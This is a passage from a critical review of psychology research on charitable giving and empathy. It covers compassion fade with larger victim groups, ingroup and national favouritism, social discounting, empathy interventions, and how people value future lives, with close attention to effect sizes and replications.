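The main weakness of the replication is its donation scale. Kogut and Ritov let students name any sum, but Majumder and colleagues asked people to imagine having earned $5 and to choose a whole number of dollars from 0 to 5. The average was about $3 in every version, and many people chose the maximum, so the scale could have hidden differences among the more generous. This problem does not affect the results for distress and compassion, which people rated on seven-point scales like the original ones. The participants also differed, since Kogut and Ritov studied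 Israeli students. That may matter, but an effect limited to such students would be much less important than the one textbooks describe.

Majumder and colleagues also point out that equal offers are not obviously rational. The drug cost $500,000 whether it saved one child or eight, so a person who would give $3 either way placed no value on saving the other seven. On this reading, the replication is evidence against the singularity effect and for scope insensitivity, although the $5 limit also left people little room to offer more for eight children than for one.

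### From one child to two

Västfjäll and colleagues argue that compassion may begin to fade with the second child. They gave 208 Swedish students an appeal for Rokia, for a nine-year-old boy named Moussa, or for both, and asked how much of 70 kronor they would donate. Students offered an average of 37.7 kronor for a single child and 26.3 for the pair, a large difference (d ≈ 0.85).

The effect was smaller with real money. When 168 other students had earned the 70 kronor, they gave an average of 24.5 to one child and 21.5 to two, a d of about 0.26. Västfjäll and colleagues report this difference as significant, but it is so only on a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility of a difference in the opposite direction. On the usual two-sided test, p is about .10.

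In a further experiment, 107 students each saw a series of appeals for one, two and eight children. They gave 24.9 kronor for one child, 23.4 for two and 21.3 for eight, a fall of about 14 per cent from one child to eight. Electrodes on their faces picked up less activity in the muscle used for smiling as the number of children rose. Västfjäll and colleagues take this as evidence that people give less to groups because they lose the warm feeling that goes with helping. The muscle recordings are better evidence for this than the questionnaires, which asked how people felt about donating. In the real-money study, people answered that question after deciding what to give, and those who had given more may have felt better for that reason.

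The team then looked for the same effect in decisions about deaths. University of Oregon students chose between two plans for dealing with a chemical leak, each with two equally likely outcomes. Under one plan, either 40 or 60 people would die, and under the other, either 150 or none. About half chose the second plan. When the researchers replaced "none" with the death of one named engineer, only 34 per cent chose it, although expected deaths rose only from 75 to 75.5. Västfjäll and colleagues attribute the drop to an aversion to losing one identified person. But the change also removed the only outcome in which nobody died, which had attracted many of the students. The study did not include a version with one unnamed death, which would have separated the two explanations.

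Butts and colleagues (2019), in *Helping one or helping many?*, pooled 41 studies with 95 separate samples and 13,259 people. They found that people said they would give less help to larger groups of victims, and also gave them less. This is the strongest evidence for compassion fade, but the samples averaged only about 140 people. A study that splits 140 people between two versions of an appeal has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if d is about 0.47 or more. Research on identified and statistical victims also relied on small samples, and its average effect almost vanished after a correction for publication bias. The pooled result on group size deserves only moderate confidence until similar corrections and large replications support it.

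Butts and colleagues also found no significant effect of group size on compassion. People faced with a larger group expected to feel less good about helping and thought their help would achieve less, and these two changes better explained the fall in giving. The term "compassion fade" is therefore misleading, since people may give less to larger groups without feeling less concern for them.

### Why might people give less to a group?

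*Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* (2013) lists several explanations and argues that they are compatible. The explanations make different predictions, though, and some have much better evidence than others.

Slovic's explanation is that emotion responds poorly to quantity. People respond to an image, and a picture of four pandas in trouble evokes much the same response as a picture of one. In 2004, Hsee and Rottenstreich found that people who saw such pictures did not give significantly more to save four pandas than to save one. Cameron and Payne cite research showing that people expect to feel worse as the number of victims rises, but their reported feelings do not match this expectation.

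Kogut and Ritov emphasise attention. They argue that we expect an individual to be a coherent whole, so we take in what we learn about a person and put it together, while our impressions of groups stay shallow. Eight names and faces therefore attract less help than one. Västfjäll and colleagues tested this by presenting eight children as a single family, in one photograph. Students offered 31.8 kronor for one child, 20.0 for eight unrelated children and 32.1 for the family of eight, as the attention account predicts. But there were only about 26 students per version, and they also rated the family as needier than the unrelated children (3.8 against 2.9 on a five-point scale). They may have given more to the family because they thought a poor household with eight children was in worse trouble.

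If people give less to groups because they see them as less coherent, the effect might depend on how people usually think about groups. Kogut, Slovic and Västfjäll (2015) report in *Scope insensitivity in helping decisions* that people prompted to think in collectivist terms gave similar amounts to groups and to single victims.

Cameron and Payne suggest instead that people could feel a great deal for a large group but stop themselves because the feeling would be a burden. In one of their experiments, 120 students read about one or eight children from Darfur, and half of the students were told beforehand that they would have to say how much they would donate. If groups fail to evoke emotion, this warning should make no difference. Students without the warning felt more compassion for eight children than for one (p = .05). Those with the warning felt slightly less for eight, although that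 difference could easily have been due to chance (p = .28).

In a second experiment, 60 students moved a slider for a minute to show how upset they were. Those who were good at managing their emotions, according to a questionnaire, were less upset by larger groups, and the rest showed no reliable difference. Among the students who managed their emotions well, feelings for eight children stayed low from the start rather than rising and then falling, which Cameron and Payne interpret as people preventing a feeling before it develops. In a third experiment, students who were told to stay detached also felt less for eight children than for one.

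Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues (2022), in *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited*, repeated the first of these experiments with 1,177 people and the original materials. Participants felt more compassion for eight children than for one (d just under 0.3), whether or not they had been warned about a donation request. The warning did little to change expectations, as about 67 per cent of those who received it expected a request, compared with 59 per cent of those who did not. Hagman and colleagues therefore also grouped people by whether they had expected a request, and again found more compassion for eight children than for one in both groups.

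Slovic and Västfjäll were on Hagman's team and favour a rival account, so they had some interest in the outcome. But participants felt more for eight children than for one, which also fits poorly with their account that emotion cannot scale up from one child to several. The replication did not cover Cameron and Payne's other two experiments, both of which were small.

Another possibility is that people think their gift to a large group would make little difference. Butts and colleagues found support for this in their pooled data, but individual experiments have had mixed results. Cameron and Payne's students thought that helping would be about equally effective for one child and for eight. Västfjäll and colleagues' students thought a gift to two children was slightly less likely to make a real difference than a gift to one (4.1 against 4.4 out of 5), but this did not account for the gap in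 their offers.

Daniel Lim and David DeSteno tested the idea more directly by falsely telling some participants that they had scored highly on a test of empathy, a trait supposed to make people better at relieving others' pain. *How Life Adversity Can Make Us Resistant to Psychic Numbing* (Arithmetic of Compassion, 2019) reports that, among people who had suffered little adversity, this increased both confidence in their ability to help and compassion for a group of eight children. So a sense of helplessness may hold compassion back, although the praise might also have lifted their mood or made them want to live up to the score.

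The last explanation is the proportion effect from Jenni and Loewenstein's road-safety scenarios. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues (1997) found that people value saving a given number of lives less when more lives are at risk, and Small and Loewenstein note that Jonathan Baron obtained similar results the same year. The finding may be less secure than it once looked, since Majumder and colleagues cite a later replication by Ziano and colleagues (2021) as a counterweight to the 1997 paper. The effect cannot explain Kogut and Ritov's results, because the drug in their story would save either all the children or none.

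### Seeing one and many side by side

In most of these experiments, each person saw either the single victim or the group. Psychologists call this separate evaluation. In joint evaluation, the same person sees both and can compare them.

Kogut and Ritov asked for donations from 185 students who had each earned 20 shekels. Students who saw only one appeal gave an average of 9.50 shekels if it was for a single identified child and 5.60 if it was for seven identified children. Another set of students saw both appeals together and could give to either or both. They gave an average of 2.45 to the child and 3.05 to the group, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and 20 of the 37 donors split their money equally. A third set could give to only one of the two, and 43 of the 62 chose the group.

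Students who had to choose between the child and the group favored the group, reversing the earlier preference, but mostly because they gave the child less. They gave the group an average of 5.29 shekels, close to what it received alone, while the average for the child fell from 9.50 to 2.29. Their total of 7.58 for all eight children was less than other students had given to the one child alone. Splitting a donation equally between the child and the group is also far from impartial, since each of the seven children in the group gets a seventh of what the single child gets.

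People often prefer the larger group when they see both options, partly because a number is hard to judge by itself. A reader who learns that eight children are sick cannot tell whether eight is a lot. Comparing eight children with one gives the reader a scale, and most people agree that saving more lives is better once they see that this is the choice. Meier (2023), in *Compassion for all*, describes an experiment in which people would give twice as much to save 200 polar bears as to save 100 if they saw both options, but the same amount for each if they saw only one. Unit asking, a fundraising technique that has donors first consider what they would give to one person, builds a similar comparison into a single appeal.

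Comparison also seems to make people calculate more and rely less on their first emotional reaction. Kogut and Ritov cite an earlier finding that people would pay more to save dolphins than to prevent skin cancer in farm workers when they judged the causes separately, but less when they judged them together. Dolphins have more emotional appeal, but few people would defend putting them ahead of farm workers' health.

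Not every bias disappears this way. Jenni and Loewenstein's participants still preferred to end all deaths at one interchange when they compared the two road-safety programmes directly. The Swedish students who saw appeals for one, two and eight children in turn gave slightly less to the larger groups. But in experiments by Garinther and colleagues (2022), people gave more to larger groups whether they saw the appeals together or one after another.

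Meier used the crowdfunding site GoFundMe to look for the same preference outside the laboratory, because donors there choose from a grid of appeals. *The Compassion Fade Effect*, a 2025 research note on the published study, reports that across nearly 30,000 projects, each extra person in the main photograph was associated with about $25 more in donations, on an average of around $3,500. Donations peaked at six people. The effect is small, and the number of people in a photograph isn't the number who will benefit. Many donors also give to a friend's appeal without looking at any others, which may have hidden part of the effect.

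## People like us and people unlike us

Kogut and Ritov had Israeli students read about sick children with Israeli names. In ordinary life, donors often choose between people who are closer to them and people who are further away, and "close" can mean at least four things: similar, in the same group, related or nearby. A nurse in Detroit is similar to a nurse in Brazil who has the same tastes and twin boys of the same age. The Brazilian nurse is in an outgroup by nationality, while a retired rancher in Hawaii is in the Detroit nurse's ingroup. Her sister in Australia is family, and a Canadian stranger in Windsor lives just across the river.

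Many experiments vary several differences between donor and recipient at once. For an American donor, a hungry child in India lives far away, belongs to another nation and probably speaks another language. If the donor prefers to help an American child, any of those differences could be the reason.

Similarity on its own seems to matter less than people expect. In one experiment, women read about Kayla, who had a broken leg. Some versions of the story made her an adult dog or a puppy, and the women felt least compassion when she was a twenty-year-old woman, the version most like themselves. Batson attributes the greater compassion for the others to parental care, but this doesn't explain the puppy well, because it got less compassion than the adult dog. Helplessness is another possible explanation, since a twenty-year-old understands why her exercises hurt and can phone a friend. The experiment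 shows that people can feel compassion for someone unlike them, but it doesn't rule out an effect of similarity. *Empathy During Crises* (2025) cites several studies in which people felt more empathy for those who resembled them.

### Eagles and Rattlers

Researchers can study group membership without similarity or history by inventing groups. Bruneau, Cikara and Saxe (2015), in *Minding the Gap*, gave Americans a few personality questions online and told them that their answers had placed them on one of two teams, the Eagles or the Rattlers, though the assignment was random. The first team to solve 100 puzzles would win a dollar for each member. Participants then read about events in the lives of people on both teams, such as sitting in gum on a park bench, and moved sliders to show how good or bad each event made them feel. Empathy here meant feeling good about someone's good luck and bad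 about their bad luck, which is closest to affective empathy.

On a scale from 0 to 100, the 322 participants' empathy averaged 69.0 for their own team and 60.9 for the other. Bruneau and colleagues call this difference parochial empathy. More serious events, such as missing a flight to a best friend's wedding, raised empathy for both teams but did not reliably change the gap.

Part of the gap may come from rivalry, because the teams were competing for money. People in competition sometimes enjoy an opponent's misfortune, which psychologists call counter-empathy. But *Empathy During Crises* also cites studies in which people favoured their own group even when only an arbitrary label separated the groups.

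### Does the gap predict who gets help?

Bruneau, Cikara and Saxe (2017), in *Parochial Empathy Predicts Reduced Altruism and the Endorsement of Passive Harm*, proposed that how people treat outsiders depends more on how their empathy is distributed between their own group and others than on how much they feel in total. One of their reasons was that people who had carried out or attempted extreme violence against another group showed strong empathy for their own side in interviews.

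In their first experiment, 84 Americans joined a team of English speakers competing against a team of Arabic speakers. Participants' empathy averaged 80.7 for the Americans and 78.3 for the Arabs, a small gap (d = 0.23). They could then solve up to 20 more puzzles, each earning ten cents for the Arab Red Crescent Society. A week later, 68 of them answered a second survey. They proposed what share of American visas should go to Arabs and divided a bonus between victims of the Boston Marathon bombing and civilian victims of drone strikes in Afghanistan and Yemen.

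People with a larger empathy gap helped Arabs less on all of these measures, with correlations above .24. In a sample of 68, a correlation of .24 is compatible with a true value from about zero to .45. But Bruneau and colleagues also studied Hungarians' attitudes to refugees and Greeks' attitudes to Germans. In all three samples, people treated the outgroup better if they had more empathy for it and worse if they had more empathy for their own group. Both results held after the researchers controlled for each person's general compassion. If both effects are real, a campaign that raised people's empathy for both groups equally might do little for outsiders.

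The evidence about outgroup empathy is more convincing than the evidence about ingroup empathy. The averages and spreads for the American sample imply that people's two empathy scores were correlated at about .7, probably in part because some people drag every slider further than others do. Among people with the same outgroup score, a high ingroup score may then partly identify those who use the top of the scale for everything. The analysis could give ingroup empathy a negative weight for that reason alone, even if feeling for Americans does Arabs no harm. Controlling for general compassion would correct only part of this problem. In the bonus task, any money for Boston reduced the money for Afghanistan and Yemen, so someone moved by both groups would still look less generous to the outgroup.

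### Own country or abroad

Studies of donations also show that people favour their own group, though the size of the preference depends a good deal on how researchers measure it. In the large replication of Kogut and Ritov's experiment with one or eight sick children, Majumder and colleagues found that identifying the children had no effect, but their nationality did. Every participant who saw pictures saw the same children. The researchers changed only the names and the stated nationality, so the same boy might be presented as an American or as a Russian called Vladimir.

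People offered less to the Russian children than to the American ones (d = −0.24), and less than to children the researchers had not identified (d = −0.19). They also felt less compassion for the Russian children, by about the same margin. Since participants could offer $0 to $5, a d of 0.24 is at most about 60 cents. Describing a child as American did not raise offers above those for an unidentified child. This looks like a penalty for outsiders rather than a bonus for compatriots, although participants may have assumed that an unidentified child was American.

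Majumder and colleagues also tested Kogut and Ritov's 2007 claim that people favour a single identified victim over several when the victim belongs to their own group. They found no sign of this, since offers for one child and for eight were similar whatever the children's nationality.

Russians are only one outgroup, and Americans have particular associations with them. In *Out-group penalties in refugee assistance*, Cattaneo, Grieco and colleagues (2025) asked 4,087 Italians to donate to Italian victims of violence or to refugees from wars in Ukraine or in Africa. People gave less to both groups of refugees than to the Italian victims. They also gave African refugees little of the donation in cash. The researchers interpret this as a subtler form of prejudice, but it may reflect doubts about how the refugees would spend the money more than a lack of feeling for them.

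Preferences between groups look larger when people see both groups at once. In *Factors impacting effective altruism*, Chan and Feldman (2025) repeated a set of studies by Jonathan Baron and Ewa Szymanska. Their sample was 1,403 Americans, about 1,050 of whom answered questions on nationality. In one question, participants imagined they could easily afford to give, and divided their money between a charity for children in their own country and a charity for children around the world. All the children were equally needy.

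On average, participants gave about 61 per cent to the children in their own country. When the other children were described as living in India, Africa or Latin America instead of "around the world", the share given at home was between 63 and 65 per cent. When two equally efficient charities differed only in whether they ran one project or five, people split their money almost evenly. Across all the versions, the preference for home had an effect size of d = 0.52 (95 per cent interval 0.47 to 0.58). Chan and Feldman had published their plan in advance, so this is among the best-supported results on biased giving.

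Chan and Feldman's d measures how far the average allocation departs from an equal split, so it is not comparable with Majumder and colleagues' 0.24, which is the gap between two groups of people who each saw one nationality. Chan and Feldman's result means that the home charity got 50% to 90% more money than the foreign one.

People still prefer to help those in their own country when they compare the options directly, so this preference is hard to dismiss as an oversight. By contrast, the preference for one child over seven reversed when students could give to only one of the two appeals. Some philosophers would defend favoring fellow citizens as a special obligation, while Baron and Szymanska count it as a bias because the same money could do as much good abroad.

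Physical distance does not seem to explain much of this. Latin America is much nearer to most Americans than India is, but the children in Latin America got almost the same share of the money as those in India (36 per cent against 35 per cent). Chan and Feldman cite a study by James and Zagefka in which people would give about 30 per cent more to flood victims from their own country than to those from a fictional one. Chan and Feldman also cite some evidence that distance matters, from a study of online crowdfunding in which lenders preferred borrowers who were closer in miles as well as in culture. But closer places also tend to be more familiar, and it is difficult to separate distance from familiarity with data of that kind.

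Chapman, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Social Identification and Charitable Giving*, pooled 40 years of research, with 109 estimates from 89,570 people. Identification here means feeling that one belongs with a person or group, and has nothing to do with identified victims. Its overall correlation with giving was .29, but that average covers several rather different relationships:

| What the researchers measured | Correlation with giving |
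|---|---|
| How strongly people identified with a group | .32 |
| Whether the group was their own or another | .15 |
| Giving as people reported it | .33 |
| Actual giving | .20 |
| Giving through a charity | .34 |
| Giving directly to individuals | .04 |

Merely sharing a group with someone accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in giving (a correlation of .15, squared). The correlation between giving and strength of identification is larger but harder to interpret, since somebody who has given to a cancer charity for ten years may feel attached to it because of the gifts.

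### The price of social distance

Personal relationships produce much larger differences. In a standard experiment, participants imagine a list of the 100 people closest to them, ranked from the dearest (1) to someone they barely know (100), and say how much money they would give up so that the person at a given position could have $75. In *Social Discounting* (2006), Bryan Jones and Howard Rachlin found that the amount falls steeply at first and then more slowly down the list. Some people would give up the full $75 for someone near the top but only $10 for someone near the bottom, according to a summary by Sharp et al. (2011).

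Social discounting is this decline in generosity as people become more distant. The curve is a hyperbola:

v = V / (1 + kN)

Here v is the amount a person would forgo for somebody at position N on the list, V is the amount for somebody at no distance, and k measures how fast their generosity falls as N increases. Suppose V is $75 and k is 0.05. For the twentieth person on the list, v is 75 / (1 + 0.05 × 20) = 75 / 2, or $37.50. For the hundredth, it is $12.50. So v falls by half of V over the first twenty places and by another third of V over the next eighty.

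The curve fits the participants' pooled choices well, but an individual's choices may follow it only loosely. The money was also hypothetical. Locey, Jones and Rachlin (2011) point out in *Real and hypothetical rewards in self-control and social discounting* that laboratory studies with large rewards almost always use hypothetical ones.

The list also stops at the hundredth person, and nearly everyone a donor could help is more distant than that. If the formula still held for the thousandth person, v would be about $1.50. It is more plausible that past some point people stop ranking strangers and think of them as members of groups, but the experiment cannot show that.

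### Is empathy the cause?

People feel more for those close to them and also give them more, but the feeling may not be why they give. A mother who pays her son's rent might do it out of compassion, because she thinks parents should, because he will look after her when she is old, or because her sisters would be shocked if she didn't.

Majumder and colleagues measured felt responsibility, one of these rival explanations, by asking participants whether they had a moral responsibility to help the child as much as they could. They took the question from Erlandsson, Björklund and Bäckström (2015), who had tested several possible causes of uneven helping and concluded that a sense of responsibility was one of them. Participants felt less responsible for the Russian children, and those who felt more responsible offered more. But participants also felt less distress and compassion for the Russian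 children, and higher levels of each went with larger offers, so the experiment cannot show which of these reactions affected the offers. Participants answered all the questions after choosing an amount, so they may have partly been explaining their choice to themselves.

Chan and Feldman's replication gives better evidence that feeling doesn't fully explain the preference for children at home. About 350 participants were asked for the *right* way to divide money between children at home and children in India, Eastern Europe, China or Africa, "ignoring your own feelings". They still favoured the children at home in every case (d between 0.40 and 0.62), about as strongly as people who simply divided the money. People may be bad at ignoring their feelings on request, but if compassion were the main cause, the instruction should have weakened the preference at least a little.

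Expected reciprocity could explain part of social discounting, since the people closest to us are the most likely to return a favour. It explains much less of the preference for children in one's own country, because a donor in Ohio has no more reason to expect anything back from a poor child in Arizona than from one in Peru.

The evidence on reputation is mixed. Chan and Feldman expected people to favour a charity that published its donors' names over one that kept them anonymous, but found the opposite (d = 0.54). Their participants only imagined giving, though, and may not have wanted to admit that they like credit. Chan and Feldman also cite a field study in which public donations were 25 per cent larger than private ones. Neither study tested whether an audience makes people favour their own group.

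Some of Chapman and colleagues' findings fit with group norms, the shared expectations about whom members should help. Giving had a correlation of .36 with identifying with the fundraiser, .24 with identifying with the people who would benefit, and .23 with identifying with other donors. Empathy for victims could hardly explain why feeling close to a fundraiser matters at least as much as feeling close to the victims. This is easier to explain if people support causes that people like them support. The near-zero correlation for gifts made directly to individuals is also hard to explain by empathy, because one would expect feeling to matter most when donors meet a needy person face to face.

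*Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (2026) argues more generally that empathy does not cause favouritism. On this view, attention, beliefs and motivation decide whom a person empathises with, and empathy then supplies the energy to help. The experiments with Eagles and Rattlers give this some support, since an arbitrary label was enough to redirect people's feelings. In *Empathic Conservatives and Moralizing Liberals*, people felt less empathy for their political opponents, which the paper attributes to their judging those opponents less moral. But this distinction makes little difference to the person who gets no help. If a donor's beliefs about Russians reduce her compassion for a Russian child, and she therefore gives less, the bias began in her beliefs but affected the child through her compassion.

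Empathy seems to be one of several reasons people favor those close to them or like them when they help, and it probably matters more in favoring friends and family than in favoring fellow citizens. To test this, researchers would need to change people's empathy for an outgroup without changing their sense of duty, and see whether their giving changed.

### Can the gap narrow?

Several experiments have tried to change such feelings. In the classic ones, reported in *Empathy and Attitudes*, Batson, Polycarpou and colleagues (1997) played students a recorded interview with a member of a stigmatised group. They told half the students to imagine how the speaker felt and the other half to stay objective and detached. The students then answered questions about the group as a whole, scored from 1 to 9, with higher scores meaning more positive attitudes.

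In the first experiment, 96 women heard Julie, a young woman with AIDS. Those who imagined her feelings had more positive attitudes to people with AIDS than those who stayed objective (an average of 6.93 against 6.41). In the second, 46 students heard Harold, a homeless man, and attitudes to homeless people differed in the same way (6.75 against 5.94). In the third, 60 students heard James, a murderer who had shot his neighbour after a long feud. The two groups' attitudes to murderers hardly differed at first (4.48 against 4.20). One or two weeks later, a caller who claimed to be doing a class survey on prisons asked them similar questions, and the gap was clear (5.42 against 4.68).

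Batson and colleagues suggest that the students resisted being swayed while they could see it happening, and later stopped resisting. This is possible, but the telephone questions were different from the laboratory ones, and they had predicted the effect on both occasions. The three main results also look fragile. Each had a p-value of about .03, and with samples this small, only differences of about 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations or more could have reached significance, so the true effects may well be smaller. There was one hint of the opposite effect. Women who learned that Julie had caught the virus through unprotected sex, and who had imagined her feelings, were slightly *less* positive about young women with AIDS, perhaps because the story felt too close to their own lives. Batson and colleagues also measured only attitudes, not whether anybody gave more.

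*Empathy During Crises* cites later studies in which prompting empathy improved attitudes to stigmatised groups, so the evidence goes beyond three small experiments. But a smaller gap does not always mean that the outgroup is better off, as the rest of Bruneau and colleagues' work with Eagles and Rattlers shows. Before some of the events, participants read a short description of the person involved. For example, they learned that Bryan was expecting his first child and working furiously to finish a project, and then read that his computer had crashed and he had lost a week's work. The gap between the teams fell from 11.3 points to 4.5.

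With minor events, though, the descriptions lowered empathy for the other team by about 3 points and for participants' own team by 10. Empathy for the other team rose only with serious events, by about 3 points. Bruneau and colleagues suggest that a small setback seems less important when you know about the rest of a person's life. Further experiments suggested that descriptions work by making people pay less attention to which team somebody is on, and that they work best when they tell the reader what the person is thinking and feeling. The gap in empathy between the two teams was 4.3 points with descriptions of that kind and 7.8 with physical descriptions.

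The most discouraging recent evidence comes from *Brief empathy interventions online can decrease but not increase empathic tendencies* (Tagesson, Wallin and Pärnamets, 2025). Hasson and colleagues had reported in *Using performance art to promote intergroup prosociality* that Americans were more empathetic towards Syrian refugees after a few sentences describing empathy as unlimited than after a few describing it as limited. Tagesson and colleagues tried to repeat this result in five studies with 4,776 people, using several outgroups and real donations. They also tested messages saying that empathy can grow with effort, or that most communities value it and expect it of their members.

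These messages generally did not increase empathy or giving, and the message that empathy is limited often reduced empathy. In Hasson and colleagues' study of refugees, 200 people read either that empathy is unlimited or that it is limited. The study had no neutral group, so the difference between the two groups could have come entirely from the message that empathy is limited.

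## Suffering now and suffering later

Emotion can lead people to neglect future suffering in at least three ways. People may feel less for someone who will fall ill in fifty years, who is a stranger to them and may not have been born, than for someone suffering today. They may be moved to rescue a person in danger but not to prevent the danger, as when a country follows the rescue of a child from a well and nobody thinks about covering the other wells. They may also respond to the relief an act brings and overlook its later effects, as when a tourist gives money to a begging child and so helps to pay the gang that sent her out.

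People can neglect those they can't identify without neglecting future suffering, and vice versa. A guardrail put up this morning may save a driver tonight, so a town that refuses to pay for one isn't neglecting the distant future. The tourist's money may harm the same child within a week, so people can also overlook later suffering in someone they have met.

### An ankle broken in 2047

Martin Hoffman's here-and-now bias applies to absent sufferers as well as future ones. Coleman and DeSteno (2024), in *Intertemporal Empathy Decline*, isolated the effect of time by changing only the date in a story. In their first experiment, 399 Americans read about Mary, who trips on her daily jog and breaks her ankle, in either 2022 or 2047. They rated their own distress and then her pain on a scale from 1 to 9. The future accident distressed them less (d = 0.23, p = .023), but they predicted about the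 same amount of pain (d = 0.15, p = .125). Intertemporal empathy decline is this tendency to feel less empathy for the same suffering when it lies in the future.

A second experiment replaced the ankle injury with an illness. Mary is out walking, in either 2023 or 2048, when she starts to wheeze and her chest tightens. As before, the 672 participants felt less distress when the illness was set in the later year (d = 0.28), and the difference in predicted pain was not significant (d = 0.14, p = .075).

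People probably expect pain in the future to be slightly less bad, although Coleman and DeSteno conclude that they expect it to be just as bad and only mind it less. In a follow-up that asked 393 people only about pain, the average ratings were 7.51 for the present and 7.41 for the future (d = 0.12). Predicted pain was slightly lower for the future in all three tests. None of these differences is significant alone, but together they cover 1,464 people and give a d of about 0.14, with a p-value of about .01. People may expect less pain because they expect better painkillers, but the difference could explain at most about half of the drop in distress.

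The question about distress is also ambiguous, because a high rating could mean affective empathy or personal distress. The later experiments added a question about how concerned people felt, which is closer to compassion, and averaged the two ratings. Ratings dropped by about the same amount on both questions.

In the third experiment, Coleman and DeSteno told 2,448 people that they could give up to $20 to the Clean Air Task Force, a charity that works to reduce air pollution, and keep the rest. Some read that donations help people suffering from respiratory illness today, and others that donations help people who will suffer from it 200 years from now. Donations averaged $10.50 in the first group and $9.89 in the second, a difference of about 6 per cent (d = 0.09, p = .022). The researchers carried out the decisions of only five participants, chosen at random, so each person had about a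 1 in 500 chance of their decision counting.

Empathy fell much more than giving did, from 6.03 to 5.33 on the nine-point scale (d = 0.34). In research on identified victims, too, appeals change feelings a good deal but donations hardly at all. In Coleman and DeSteno's statistical model, lower empathy accounts for a loss of 91 cents, more than the whole gap in giving. On that estimate, people who felt equally strongly would have given slightly more to people in the future. But participants rated their feelings after choosing a donation, so some may have adjusted their feelings to fit the gift. The promise to help people in 200 years may also have been harder to believe, even though the rest of the description was the same.

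Coleman and DeSteno estimate that a difference of this size would mean 3.8 million Americans giving less to causes that help future generations. An online study with a 61-cent gap can't support that forecast. Vicente and Rodríguez Nuesch write in *Numbing Toward Future Generations* (2024) that the decline in empathy limits people's motivation to support future-focused causes and policies. The donation experiment supports this only weakly, and people still gave 94 per cent as much to help strangers two centuries away.

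The last experiment tested whether imagining future suffering in detail could close the gap in empathy. Of its 1,179 participants, one group read about Mary wheezing in the present, and two groups read about her wheezing 200 years from now. One of the two future groups also spent 30 seconds imagining the scene in detail, including her facial expression and the sounds she made. The future group that didn't do this exercise felt less empathy than the other two groups (d = 0.40), and the group that did felt about as much as the group that read about the present.

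The people who read about the present did no such exercise, though. If they had also spent 30 seconds picturing Mary's face, they might have felt more too, and the gap might have reopened. The experiment shows that vivid imagining can make up for distance in time, but not that distance lowers empathy *because* future people are hard to picture. It also didn't measure donations. In the kindergarten studies by Moche and colleagues, a similar exercise about a child on Christmas morning increased feelings but not donations, so vividness alone may not lead people to give more.

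### One future person and a whole generation

However, Coleman and DeSteno also found that people showed less moral discounting, which means counting the welfare of future people for less because they live later, after reading about someone ill in the future rather than today. In their second experiment, participants read about Mary's illness, set in either 2023 or 2048, and then rated how far they agreed that we should value the lives of people born 25, 50 or 100 years from now equally with the lives of people today. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement averaged 4.33 among those who read about Mary in 2048 and 3.81 among those who read about her in 2023 (d = 0.32).

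A follow-up with 1,012 people added a group who read no story. Agreement averaged 5.13 after the story about the future, 4.69 after the one about the present and 4.58 with no story. So reading about someone suffering in the future raised the value people placed on future generations, while reading about someone suffering now made no reliable difference.

People thus felt less for the future Mary but judged her generation's claims to be stronger. This is probably because few people think about the inhabitants of 2048 when they fill in a survey, and a story about one of them reminds them that these people will exist. Coleman and DeSteno's model suggests that the weaker distress reduced this gain a little, although they had not planned that analysis. Campaigners for future generations might therefore do better to mention a future person than nobody, even if that person moves readers less than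 a present sufferer would. But participants answered immediately after the story and gave up nothing by doing so, and nobody checked whether the change lasted.

### Three people now or 300 in fifty years

The same participants also said whether they would rather treat 3 people with a respiratory disease now or 300 people in 50 years. On a scale from 1 (definitely the 3) to 7 (definitely the 300), the average answer was 3.20, so participants leaned on average towards treating the 3 now. People who had read about the future Mary leaned less towards the present than the others (d = 0.34).

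Suppose somebody is exactly indifferent between the two options, and that the only reason is the date. We can then work out how quickly a future life loses value for that person. If r is the yearly rate of discounting, then

3 = 300 / (1 + r)^50

so (1 + r)^50 = 100, and r is the fiftieth root of 100, minus 1, or about 0.096. Indifference therefore means discounting lives by about 9.6 per cent a year, at which rate a life loses half its value every seven and a half years. Anybody who prefers to treat the 3 people must, on the same assumptions, be discounting even faster.

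A constant rate of 9.6 per cent has extreme consequences, since it makes one life today worth 10,000 lives in a century and 100 million in two. Most people don't go that far, according to Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*. They surveyed about 3,000 American households, asking people to choose between programmes that cost the same but saved different numbers of lives at different times. One question offered 100 lives now or 200 lives in 25 years. The table shows how many future lives the median respondent needed to match one life today, with the yearly rate worked out in the same way as above. (Cropper and colleagues use a slightly different formula, which gives lower rates.)

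| Delay | Future lives equal to one life now, median answer | Yearly rate | Lives needed at a constant 9.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.3 | 18% | 1.6 |
| 25 years | 6 | 7.4% | 10 |
| 100 years | 45 | 3.9% | 10,000 |

The median answers fall steeply at first and then more slowly, much as generosity does with social distance. Respondents also disagreed widely. When the delay was 100 years, 47 per cent would rather save 100 people today than 7,000 later. At every delay, about a tenth of respondents preferred the future programme even when it saved fewer lives.

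People have several reasons besides feeling to prefer saving lives now, so these rates don't measure feeling alone. Cropper and colleagues surveyed 564 households around Washington, using delays of 25 and 50 years, and asked people who always chose to save lives now to explain why. Thirty-two per cent said that one should live day by day, 31 per cent said that better technology would save people in the future, and 15 per cent said that the future is uncertain. About 7 per cent said that the life they saved might be their own or a relative's. People aren't always good at explaining their choices, but better technology and uncertainty are sensible considerations.

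They could even explain indifference between the 3 and the 300 without any discounting. Someone who counts every life equally will be indifferent if the 300 people have a one in a hundred chance of benefiting from the treatment. A donor could reasonably reach that estimate by thinking there is a one in ten chance that the programme will still be running in 50 years and an independent one in ten chance that, despite medical progress, the treatment will still be needed. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether a life should count for less *because* it comes later, but almost everybody accepts that a donor may allow for the chance that help won't arrive.

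Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilistic Price of Life Across Time*, told people the odds of saving a life, to separate doubt about success from the effect of distance in time. In one experiment, 489 Americans chose between a 50 per cent chance of saving one person now and some other chance of saving one person in the future. On average, they treated the 50 per cent chance now as equal to a 58.4 per cent chance in 100 years and a 65.5 per cent chance in 100,000 years. A life a century away therefore counted for about 86 per cent as much as a life today, a discount of less than 0.2 per cent a year. If that figure is right, most of the apparent indifference to the future in older surveys was doubt about whether help would work.

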